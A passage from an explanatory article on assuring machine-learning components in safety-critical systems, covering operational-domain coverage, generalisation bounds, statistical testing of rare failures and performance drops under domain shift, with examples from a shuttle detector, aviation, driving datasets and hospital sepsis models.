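With 10 seconds left, this distance is about 633 feet, so tests can leave out aircraft that are 1,000 feet apart. With about 26 seconds or more left, tests need to cover every gap in the ODD. Removing situations in which the aircraft are already moving apart then leaves 76,416 combinations.

Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover these combinations. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn it into new simulations.

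Some of the reductions are easier to defend than others. The altitude limit follows from how fast the aircraft can move, assuming the other one flies level. But real aircraft also climb and descend, and the previous advice affects what the system advises next, so testing all 76,416 combinations would not fully cover the original five variables. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, since a faulty model might tell one of them to turn back towards the other.

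The percentage also depends on bin width. Halving the width in all three remaining variables would multiply the number of combinations by about eight and lower the coverage for the same data. A single data point is enough to count a bin as covered. Stefani and colleagues accept that full coverage would show only that tests had reached every region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

### Full bins in the wrong proportions

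A dataset can include every condition and still have far too much of some and too little of others. In their August paper, Stefani and colleagues measure this for each parameter with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share that condition $x$ should have and $Q(x)$ is its share in the data. The result is zero if the two shares match for every condition, and grows as they diverge. If the operator offers test data with 5% rain, from the dry city, for the city with 40% rain, the divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.05) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.95), or about 0.56 with natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating 0.5 or more as a fail and anything under 0.05 as excellent, though no regulator has set these limits.

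They applied the measure to simulations of a collision-avoidance system. For the difference in altitude, the data filled about 90% of the bins but clearly failed on divergence, at 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet on either side. However, the same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V, and the target distribution was an assumption based on expert knowledge. The example shows that data can fill most of the bins without matching the target proportions, but it doesn't show that the suggested limits separate safe datasets from unsafe ones.

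They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option. With so much data, that test flags even trivial deviations, and it failed a parameter whose distribution was almost exactly as intended. Checking parameters one at a time can also miss gaps in how they combine. For example, a dataset can have the right share of images with rain and the right share with low sun, but no image with both.

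Covering rare conditions in a test set can conflict with keeping them in their correct proportions. In a representative set of 10,000 images, a condition that occurs once in 10,000 will appear about once, which is too few to test it. A set designed for coverage has more such images, but its overall score no longer estimates the failure rate in service. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing for this reason. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cat pictures measures 94%, and one who uses mostly dog pictures measures 86%. For the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the correct figure is 90.7%.

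As he points out, either tester could have found the correct figure by weighting the results by the real proportions. The same remedy works for a test set designed for coverage. Testers can collect plenty of images of every condition, measure the error rate in each, and average the rates, weighting each by how often its condition occurs where the system will run. They need to know those frequencies and to have enough images of each condition to put useful statistical bounds on its error rate.

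### Deriving the domain from data

So far, experts have defined the domain and engineers have then collected data to match it. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) start with the data and define the domain from it. They argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter but can hardly work out all the dependencies between parameters in advance, especially when weather is involved.

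In their method, each recorded operating condition becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function around it. The function $\alpha_i$ equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. A formula combines all the functions into a single score for any condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two anchors each give a condition 0.5, its score is 0.75. The condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which engineers calibrate on held-out data. They can also supply examples known to be outside the domain, and the algorithm shrinks the nearby bells until those examples score low enough. The resulting boundary can curve around gaps in the data, whereas a convex shape enclosing all the points might include conditions that don't belong.

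Christensen and colleagues validated the method on artificial benchmarks and a real aviation case. Deriving the boundary automatically saves expert work and always gives the same result for the same data. But the boundary describes where data exist, which may differ from where the system has to work. Engineers who film only in dry weather will derive a dry domain, and their dataset will appear to cover it well. The method also merges near-identical records to keep repeated visits from affecting the boundary, so the derived domain shows which conditions occur but not how often.

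For these reasons, a derived domain is better used to check a written one than to replace it. Conditions inside the written domain but outside the derived one show where data are missing. If service records produce a region outside the written domain, the experts may have set a range too narrowly, as with the cargo aircraft. Wiesbrock's approach could then add the frequencies. Each method covers a weakness of the others, but they have so far been demonstrated only separately, on different systems.

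### Does the written domain match the network's?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy object to relying on any human description of the domain. People describe a street in terms of rain, junctions and cyclists, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may not match any of those words. Fog is hard for people, for example, but it may not be the hardest condition for a particular network. Ryan and McDermid conclude that testing based on a list of human-described conditions will miss problems and give false confidence, and that adding more conditions to the list will at best "plug a few more holes".

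One of their examples is an image classifier that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle. The street art is the better example, because the Tempe case may show only that a list was incomplete. A longer list written by people could have included people pushing bicycles.

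Ryan and McDermid propose starting with a human description of the domain, training the network, and then probing it to find where it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps to design safeguards, and would retrain only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid offer no experiment and say they are unsure whether the approach is feasible.

Supporters of written domains can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that operators and regulators can't use a boundary defined by millions of pixel values. An operator has to know when to keep the shuttle in the depot, and a regulator has to know what it is approving. The York proposal also needs a human description to start from, and someone has to translate its findings back into human terms. EASA's sensor parameters, such as blur and contrast, already bring the description somewhat closer to what the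 network receives.

The objection is stronger against treating coverage as proof that the network works. Stefani and colleagues concede that two situations that look different to a person may be nearly the same in a network's internal representation, and that covering the ODD doesn't guarantee that tests cover that representation evenly. They regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary and leave the internal kind to future work. Until someone develops it, a test set can fill every bin of the shuttle's ODD without containing a mural of a bus, because nobody thought to make murals a parameter.

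## Showing that a model generalises inside its domain

A test set that covers the shuttle's whole ODD still gives only a measured error rate. The safety case needs a claim about the error rate in service, so engineers must show how much the two could differ. They can use the training data and the model's complexity to calculate a limit on this difference, or they can measure the error on test data not used in training. Measuring works better for large networks, but it takes very many tests to show that a failure is rare.

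### The gap and its bound

EASA measures the generalisation gap $G$ from the training error:

$$G = |E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}|$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the model's error on its training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ is its expected error in operation. Developers can also measure the gap from the test error. That usually makes it smaller, because a model tends to do best on its own training images.

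Nobody can calculate $G$ exactly, but a *generalisation bound* states that it is probably small:

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable gap and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the detector is wrong on 1% of its training images. The developers can then claim, with 95% confidence, that it will be wrong on less than 3% of images in service.

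The 5% is the maximum chance of drawing a dataset for which the bound fails, not the chance that the detector misses someone. If a hundred teams each collected their own images and trained their own detector, the bound would fail for about five of them at most, because their images happened to be unrepresentative. A team could not tell from its own data whether its bound had failed.

EASA turns this into two objectives in the second issue of its *Concept Paper*. Objective LM-04 is for the applicant (the company seeking approval) to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" when preparing for training. Objective LM-14 is for the applicant to verify those bounds on the test set afterwards. If the bound allows an error of 3% and the test error is 5%, one of the assumptions behind the bound is probably wrong. The applicant also has to pass the final test performance on to the safety assessment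 and explain any divergence from the measures it used for LM-04.

EASA's 2026 draft appears to keep both requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) matches the objectives of the second issue to a newer set, apparently from the proposed third issue. In the newer set, LM-14 becomes SU-LM-14, and there are separate *a priori* and *a posteriori* objectives on generalisation. Applicants meet the *a posteriori* objective with evidence from the finished model.

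### Why bounds from training data are loose

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis related the gap to the complexity of the family of models that a training program can choose from. The usual measure of that complexity, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

Each rule in one family locks the shuttle's doors above a certain speed, and the training program picks that speed. For one recorded speed, the program can pick a rule that locks the doors or one that leaves them open. For two different speeds, no rule locks the doors at the lower speed and leaves them open at the higher one, so the family's VC dimension is 1. A family with a VC dimension of one million can fit any labels on some set of a million images, even random labels.

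For a VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, EASA prints this bound:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With ten million examples, $\delta$ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the gap for the door rule is below 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, the same formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^6 \times \ln 20 + \ln 20}{10^7}} \approx 0.55$$

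A detector that made no errors in training could therefore be wrong 55% of the time in service, which is worse than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin to decide whether a pedestrian is present. Reducing the permitted gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion training images. Accepting a higher risk that the bound fails would barely reduce that number, because the term with $\delta$ adds only 3 to a numerator of about 3 million.

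The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of images. The family includes models that memorise the training images and guess on all others. Training on real labels tends not to produce such models, and street scenes are far from arbitrary, but the formula uses neither fact. A result of 0.55 therefore leaves open whether the network generalises well.

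*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint projects in which EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied neural networks for aircraft. The first used visual landing guidance as its example, and the second used a system that spots other aircraft. From the first project, EASA concluded that generalisation bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

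EASA's *MLEAP* summarises a later two-year project in which Airbus Protect and two partners tested several bounds on the gap, first on small models and then on aviation tasks, including finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

The MLEAP team also warns that some measures of complexity tend to rank models in the wrong order. Norm-based measures use the size of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than how many it has, on the theory that smaller weights make a simpler model. But models that score as riskier on some of these measures tend to generalise better. A company that chose its detector by such a measure could end up with a worse detector.

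### Sharper bounds, and checking every input

EASA mentions model compression as one way to get a stronger bound. If a short description reproduces a large network's behaviour, the bound can depend on the length of the description. For a model that fits into $b$ bits, under a coding scheme that the developers fixed before they saw the data, a standard result limits how far the true error can exceed the training error:

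$$E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} \le \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With ten million examples, the limit is about 0.17 for a detector that compresses to 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits). That is much better than 0.55 but still useless for showing that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred.

Other researchers have calculated bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy did this for networks that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Their best bound on the error was about 16%, while the measured test error was about 3%. Recent work includes *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026). EASA doesn't rule out applicants relying on sharper bounds in the foreseeable future, but as of August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still describes bounds from learning theory as too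 loose to meet the *a priori* objective for large networks.

That paper proposes to meet the *a posteriori* objective by dividing each input variable into steps and checking every combination. If the system gives the right answer for all of them, nobody has to estimate an error rate or know how often each condition occurs. This is practical for a system with few inputs. VerticalCAS, the experimental collision-avoidance system, has about 55 million combinations, which a computer checking 10,000 a second would finish in about an hour and a half.

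Testing every possible input is infeasible for a camera. The number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits, and someone would have to supply the right answer for each image. Testing inputs at fixed steps also leaves the values between the steps untested, so engineers must either round the inputs to those steps or prove separately that the network behaves correctly between them.

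### Measuring on a held-out test set

For a pedestrian detector, that leaves measurement. A bound based on training data has to allow for every model the training program might have picked, because the program picked the one that suited those images. The test images had no influence on the choice, so each one is simply a trial of a fixed model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the error rate $\hat{R}$ in $n$ independent trials is likely to be from the true rate $R$:

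$$P(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}445$$

About 18,400 test images are therefore enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however many weights the model has. The VC bound required 124 billion training images for the same precision. But halving the margin takes four times as many test images, so a margin of half a point requires about 74,000 and a tenth of a point about 1.8 million.

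EASA suggests using generalisation bounds from the testing phase until sharper bounds are available, but this requires a large test set in addition to the training data. If the same test set supplies both the bound for objective LM-04 and the check for objective LM-14, the check can't fail. An applicant could solve this by using one test set to set the bound and another to verify it.

### Rare failures

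One percentage point is far too coarse for the shuttle, whose limit is 30 failures per million trips. For rare failures, it is more efficient to count trips without any. If each trip fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the operator needs enough trips to bring this chance down to 5%:

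$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 30 in a million | About 100,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |

A shuttle that makes 40 trips a day would take almost seven years to make 100,000 trips and about 205 years to make 3 million. A log of 50,000 trips without a failure only rules out failure rates above about 60 per million trips, which is twice the limit.

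A shuttle that meets its limit can still fail the test. In the dry city, the true rate was 19.5 failures per million trips, well under the limit of 30, yet a shuttle with that rate has only about a 14% chance of completing 100,000 trips without a failure. The operator could plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 158,000 trips. It has to decide this in advance, because extending a test each time the shuttle fails it raises the chance of passing by luck. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer needs a system much safer than the limit requires, or far more trips.

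### What the figures assume

All these numbers depend on how engineers obtained the test cases, what they did with the model afterwards, and what they counted as an error.

The test cases must be an independent sample of the conditions in which the system will operate, in the right proportions. Cima and colleagues say that any performance guarantee requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules would require representative test data and independent datasets.

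With video, it is easy to build a test set that is not independent of the training data. The second issue of the *Concept Paper* describes an independent test set as one that shares no data points with the training and validation sets. A team could meet this description by putting every odd-numbered frame of a video into the training set and every even-numbered frame into the test set, although neighbouring frames are almost identical. Splitting the data by day or by trip is much safer.

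The test images also have to be independent. Suppose the 18,000 images in a test set come from 60 trips, with 300 frames from each. In the worst case, the detector is right on every frame of a trip or wrong on every frame, because the light and the people stay much the same. The engineers then have only 60 independent results, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 18 percentage points instead of one.

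The test labels must also be accurate. If the people labelling the images overlook one pedestrian in 200, the test can't show that a detector misses only one in 10,000, because a detector that overlooked the same pedestrians would get a perfect score.

The figures also apply only to a fixed model. If engineers see the test results, adjust the detector and test again on the same images, the test set in effect becomes a second validation set. Cima and colleagues allow developers to compare several models on one test set, but only under careful control, because the comparison can otherwise invalidate the guarantees. If a team fixes 20 versions in advance and wants a margin of one point that holds for all of them at once, it needs about 33,400 images instead of 18,400. There is no such simple correction if the team keeps creating new versions in response to the results. EASA warns that developers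 who go back to change the data or the training may need a new test set.

The model can also change before it is installed in the vehicle, because engineers often round its numbers or simplify it so that it runs fast enough on a small computer. EASA therefore asks for a second evaluation on the test set, using the version that will run in service. It doesn't currently accept models that keep learning during operation, because they would no longer be the models that were tested.

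Finally, engineers have to count errors that matter for safety. A detector that processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in one of them usually does no harm, because it finds the person a tenth of a second later. Missing the same person for three seconds may be fatal. A miss rate of 1% per frame could mean that the detector occasionally loses each person for a moment, or that it never sees one person in a hundred. A better measure for the shuttle is the share of people it fails to detect in time to brake.

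### Weak spots behind a good average

EASA's *MLEAP* asks what an accuracy of 95% means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians on the shuttle's loop, and the detector misses 60% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is

$$0.995 \times 0.5\% + 0.005 \times 60\% \approx 0.8\%$$

This meets a limit of 1%. A test set with 18,445 pedestrians would include about 92 wheelchair users, and the detector would miss about 55 of them. This failure would be obvious in the results for wheelchair users, but not in the overall score.

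Reporting results for each part of the domain reveals such weaknesses, but it takes more data. The retrained detector must detect 299 wheelchair users without a miss before the engineers can claim a miss rate below 1% for this group, and the test set contains less than a third of that number. If the engineers recorded pedestrians as they came, they would need about 60,000 to find enough wheelchair users. It would be better to seek out wheelchair users deliberately, then reweight the results to match their natural frequency when calculating the overall miss rate.

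The engineers also need more images per group when they test more groups. With 300 images and no misses for each of the 1,125 pairs of parameter values, they can claim a miss rate below 1% for any single pair at 95% confidence. But if the detector's true miss rate were exactly 1% for every pair, about 56 of the 1,125 would pass by luck. The engineers need about 1,000 images for each pair to have 95% confidence in all the claims together. Because one image covers many pairs, this raises the minimum size of the test set from 7,500 images to about 25,000.

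Even this won't reveal a weakness in a group that nobody listed. The MLEAP team recommends supplementing bounds with simulations of different scenarios, detailed error analysis, and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers chosen to contain the right one with a stated frequency. Examining individual errors is the most likely of these to reveal a missing parameter, since an engineer may notice that several missed pedestrians were all carrying umbrellas.

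### From test results to a safety argument

A test result becomes part of a safety case only when someone connects it to a hazard and defends the assumptions behind the result. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used method for this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving the safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for its part of the argument.

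The shuttle's engineers would start from the limit of 30 failures per million trips. Suppose they allow half of these, 15 per million, for pedestrians that the detector misses, and that someone steps into the shuttle's path on one trip in ten. The detector may then miss at most 150 people per million such encounters, or about 1 in 6,700. To claim this at 95% confidence, the engineers need about 20,000 independent encounters without a miss. If they counted trips instead, they would need about 200,000, because nobody steps out on most trips.

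The argument then needs a claim for each assumption:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 6,700 is strict enough | Counts of how often people step out on this loop |
| The test encounters represent the loop | Comparison with recorded frequencies of weather, light and types of pedestrian |
| The test data are independent of the training data | A split by day, and records of who had access to the test set |
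| The detector meets the limit | No misses in 20,000 encounters, with results for each part of the domain |
| The vehicle runs the model that passed | The same results on the vehicle's own computer |

If any of these claims is false, even a good test result no longer supports the top claim. For example, if people step out on one trip in five, the permitted miss rate halves and the engineers need 40,000 encounters.

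Cima and colleagues report that the first CoDANN project considered how generalisation guarantees fit into a safety assessment alongside other measures, such as monitoring in operation and filtering the network's output. Adding a second sensor seems to reduce the testing needed. Suppose a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, catches 99 of every 100 people that the camera's detector misses. The detector could then miss 1.5% of people instead of 0.015%, and about 200 encounters without a miss would be enough to show that it meets this limit.

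But the engineers also have to show that the lidar catches 99% of the people *the detector misses*, which requires testing it on 299 such people. If the detector misses 1.5% of people, finding 299 of them takes about 20,000 encounters, the same number as before. The second sensor reduces the testing needed only if the engineers can argue from physics that the two sensors fail for different reasons. They can then test the lidar on any 299 people. That argument is fairly good for low sun, which can blind a camera but affects a lidar much less, and weaker for rain, which can degrade both.

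## What happens to performance when the domain changes

The tests so far show how well the shuttle's detector works on the hospital loop. The operator now wants to use it in the second town, with its tram tracks and late-night service. It may work almost as well there, or much worse. Theory can explain what any drop in performance depends on, but one part of the drop can't be measured without labelled data from the new town. In experiments, the drop has ranged from a few percentage points to more than half of a model's accuracy.

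### A limit on the error in the new domain

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{old},\text{new}) + \lambda$$

The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$, is the model's error in the old domain, which engineers have already estimated from their test set.

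The second term measures the distance between the domains. Suppose two detectors disagree about whether a pedestrian is present in 2% of images from the first town and 12% of images from the second. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so together they make at least 10 percentage points' worth of errors in the second town that tests in the first could not have revealed. Half the distance $d$ is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any two models that the training program could have produced. Engineers can measure it without labels, because they can see that two models disagree without knowing which is right.

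Searching every pair of models is infeasible, so Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell which domain an input came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated distance is zero. If it is always right, half the distance is 1, and the bound allows the model to be wrong on every input. A classifier would easily tell night scenes with tram tracks from daytime scenes on the hospital loop, so the operator would learn nothing from the bound. The estimate also tends to be too low, so even a small value doesn't guarantee a small error.

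The estimate can still rank domains. Ben-David and colleagues trained models to judge whether product reviews were positive, and tested them on clothing reviews. Models trained on product categories more distant from clothing made more errors. The ranking was correct even though the distance alone was above one half for books and DVDs, which put the bound above the error rate of random guessing.

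The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the best single model's errors in the two domains. Suppose the shuttle also has a model that predicts from a close-up whether a person at the kerb will cross. In the first town, 90% of these people cross. In the second, 90% are waiting for a tram. The close-ups look the same in both towns, so the distance between the domains is zero. A model that always predicts crossing is wrong 10% of the time in the first town and 90% of the time in the second. A model that always predicts waiting has these error rates reversed. If the close-ups give no clue to who will cross, no model can have a total error below 100%, so $\lambda$ is 1.

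Unlabelled images from the second town would not reveal this problem because they look just like those from the first, so someone has to record what the people did. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough labelled data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt an old model. They assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible for product reviews, since words of praise mean much the same in a review of a toaster as in a review of a novel. A shuttle operator would need to argue similarly that the right answer for a given image is the same in both towns.

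According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, existing data can't guarantee performance in conditions they don't contain unless developers add further assumptions. For example, if a detector's data come from one town and include no night-time scenes, any claim about how it works at 11 p.m. must rely on an assumption or on new data.

### Benchmarks from 2020

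Two benchmarks from 2020 established how large the losses can be and how hard they are to prevent. *WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets in which the domain changes in a realistic way. These are some of its results for models with ordinary training:

| Task | What changes | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
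| Naming animals in wildlife photos | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding ears of wheat | Continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing program code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Spotting toxic comments | From the average to the worst-served group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

(Each task has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

In the last row, every group was already in the training data. The weak group's poor results didn't show in the average, just as the shuttle's failures in rain didn't show in the first city's average.

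A lower score in a new place may mean that the task is harder there, rather than that the model transferred badly. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the ears harder for any model to count. The wheat study therefore tested both models on the new continent, and the better one had trained on some images from there. The 13.7-point difference between them is a fair measure of the effect of the change. The tissue comparison lacks this control, so harder slides may explain part of the drop. The result at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

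WILDS selected datasets with large drops in performance and left out others where a real change of domain did little harm. The table therefore shows that large losses occur, but not how common they are.

By 2020, researchers had published many training methods meant to prevent a model from losing accuracy in new domains. One of them, CORAL, adjusts a model so that its internal features have the same averages and correlations in every training domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing eight of these methods with ordinary training on equal terms. The researchers trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets, each time keeping one domain out of training for the test. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. When the models were tuned on held-out data from the training domains, CORAL scored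 67.2% and ordinary training 67.0%. Tuning on data from the test domain raised both scores by about two points, but a developer who has no data from the new domain can't do that. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but often compared their methods with weaker versions of ordinary training.

### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Most developers now start from a model already trained on a huge dataset. A well-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP did far better than older models on sketches and paintings, and many researchers concluded that it could generalise to new domains.

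Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP had simply seen plenty of sketches and paintings in training. They filtered a web dataset down to 57 million natural photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. This model recognised 17.8% of the objects in drawings and other artwork. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with artwork, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

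More photographs didn't close the gap. At training sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only model was only about 40% as accurate on most artwork tests as a model trained on unfiltered images. So CLIP's success on artwork came largely from having artwork in its training data. The photograph-only model still generalised a little, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer artworks to reach a given score.

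DomainBed's result also needs updating for pretrained models. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on five of its datasets, starting from a version of CLIP:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Wildlife cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, used as it is | 71.5 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary further training on other domains | 65.5 | 39.0 |
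| Best single special method | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Further training that includes the new domain | 86.8 | 92.4 |

The best special method now beats ordinary training by 12.6 points. Several successful methods keep the model close to its pretrained state, because ordinary further training can destroy useful knowledge. On average, such training left the model worse than before. But on wildlife camera images, even the best method scored 34 points lower than a model trained on images from the same cameras.

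These benchmarks may also overstate how well pretrained models generalise. Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some test images in the pretraining data, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that such overlap may be why the standard tests have become too easy. Pretraining has helped less in chemistry. In *BOOM* (2025), three pretrained models predicted the properties of familiar kinds of molecules better than the same models without pretraining, but were not significantly better on unfamiliar kinds.

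Newer models that answer questions about images have weaknesses too. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 40,000 instances of common objects that were incidental to the scene or had an unusual form, and performance fell noticeably. Some of the drop occurred because the benchmark used objects that other image models had scored poorly. The result still matters for safety, because a partly hidden child at the edge of a street scene is an object of this kind.

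Lin and colleagues also note that outsiders can't inspect the training data of most such models. If coverage explains most of a pretrained model's success, the shuttle's operator needs to know whether the supplier's data included tram stops at night, and the supplier may not say.

### Driving in another city

Many driving experiments use nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Its standard split includes both cities in the training data and the test data, so, as *CityGen* (2026) points out, a good score doesn't show that a model can handle a new city. Several recent experiments instead train on one city and test on the other.

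In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path directly from camera images, on Boston alone. They then tested it in three districts of Singapore:

| Test location | Distance from the human driver's path (m) | Planned paths that hit something (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |
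| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |

The distance roughly doubled, while the collision rate rose by a factor of 10 to 50. The distance is almost the same in Queenstown and One-North, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Similar average errors can therefore occur with very different levels of danger, even in two districts of one city.

These figures come from comparing planned paths with recordings. They aren't crash rates, because the model never controlled a car and other road users couldn't react to it. The Boston figure of 0.01% is so low that rounding alone could change the factors considerably. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, which makes this move harder than most. But the nuScenes cars carried the same sensors in both cities, so an operator that also changes its cameras could lose more performance.

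When *RoCA* (2025) tested a driving model moved between Boston and Singapore, a lack of local data caused at least a quarter to a third of the model's distance from the driver's path. Difficult streets may explain much of the rest. The test used only scenes in which the car has to turn. A small version of SparseDrive trained in Boston was on average 1.06 m from the driver's path in Singapore. Retraining it on labelled Singapore data reduced this to 0.79 m, and the collision rate fell from 0.28% to 0.20%. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, retraining reduced the distance from 1.01 m to 0.67 m and halved the collision rate.

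Training in several cities seems to help a driving model in a new one. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) retrained a small part of a driving model on three of four cities (Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore), then tested it on the fourth. The retrained model beat the original in every held-out city, including Singapore, the only one that drives on the left. The test used recordings, so it doesn't show that the model would drive safely in a new city.

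A change in weather or light can affect performance as much as a change of city. In 2021, Christos Sakaridis and colleagues released ACDC, a set of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, with matching images of the same places in good conditions. Models trained on clear daytime streets did worst at night, so a shuttle that has only run in daylight may perform poorly after dark.

### Hospitals

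Some evidence comes from medical products already in use. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

A Michigan team measured how often Epic's model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the team found 63%. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

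A change of hospital doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently from Epic. But definitions can realistically change when a model moves to a new hospital. If two hospitals disagree about what counts as sepsis, the same patient record has different right answers, and $\lambda$ is large.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and, according to *STAT News*, advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the original model's performance across nine hospitals in one network. Although the hospitals shared an owner and software, they were not a single domain. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses.

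A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call such associations shortcuts and note that developers usually discover them only when a model starts to misclassify images. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had a far higher share of pneumonia patients. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could do well on pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. On the same kind of measure as Epic's, the pneumonia model scored 93% at the two systems it had trained on and 82% at a third.

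### Should a model work in every hospital?

One response to these failures is to demand better models. The tumour task in *WILDS*, for example, scores models on hospitals outside the training set. Under this approach, a developer tests the model at several such hospitals before selling it, and a buyer treats success there as evidence that it will work elsewhere.

Alexey Youssef and colleagues rejected this approach in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, arguing that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep repeating the test. A model that works at five other hospitals may still fail at a sixth, or work there at first and later stop. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a model that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms that become less common as the virus mutates.

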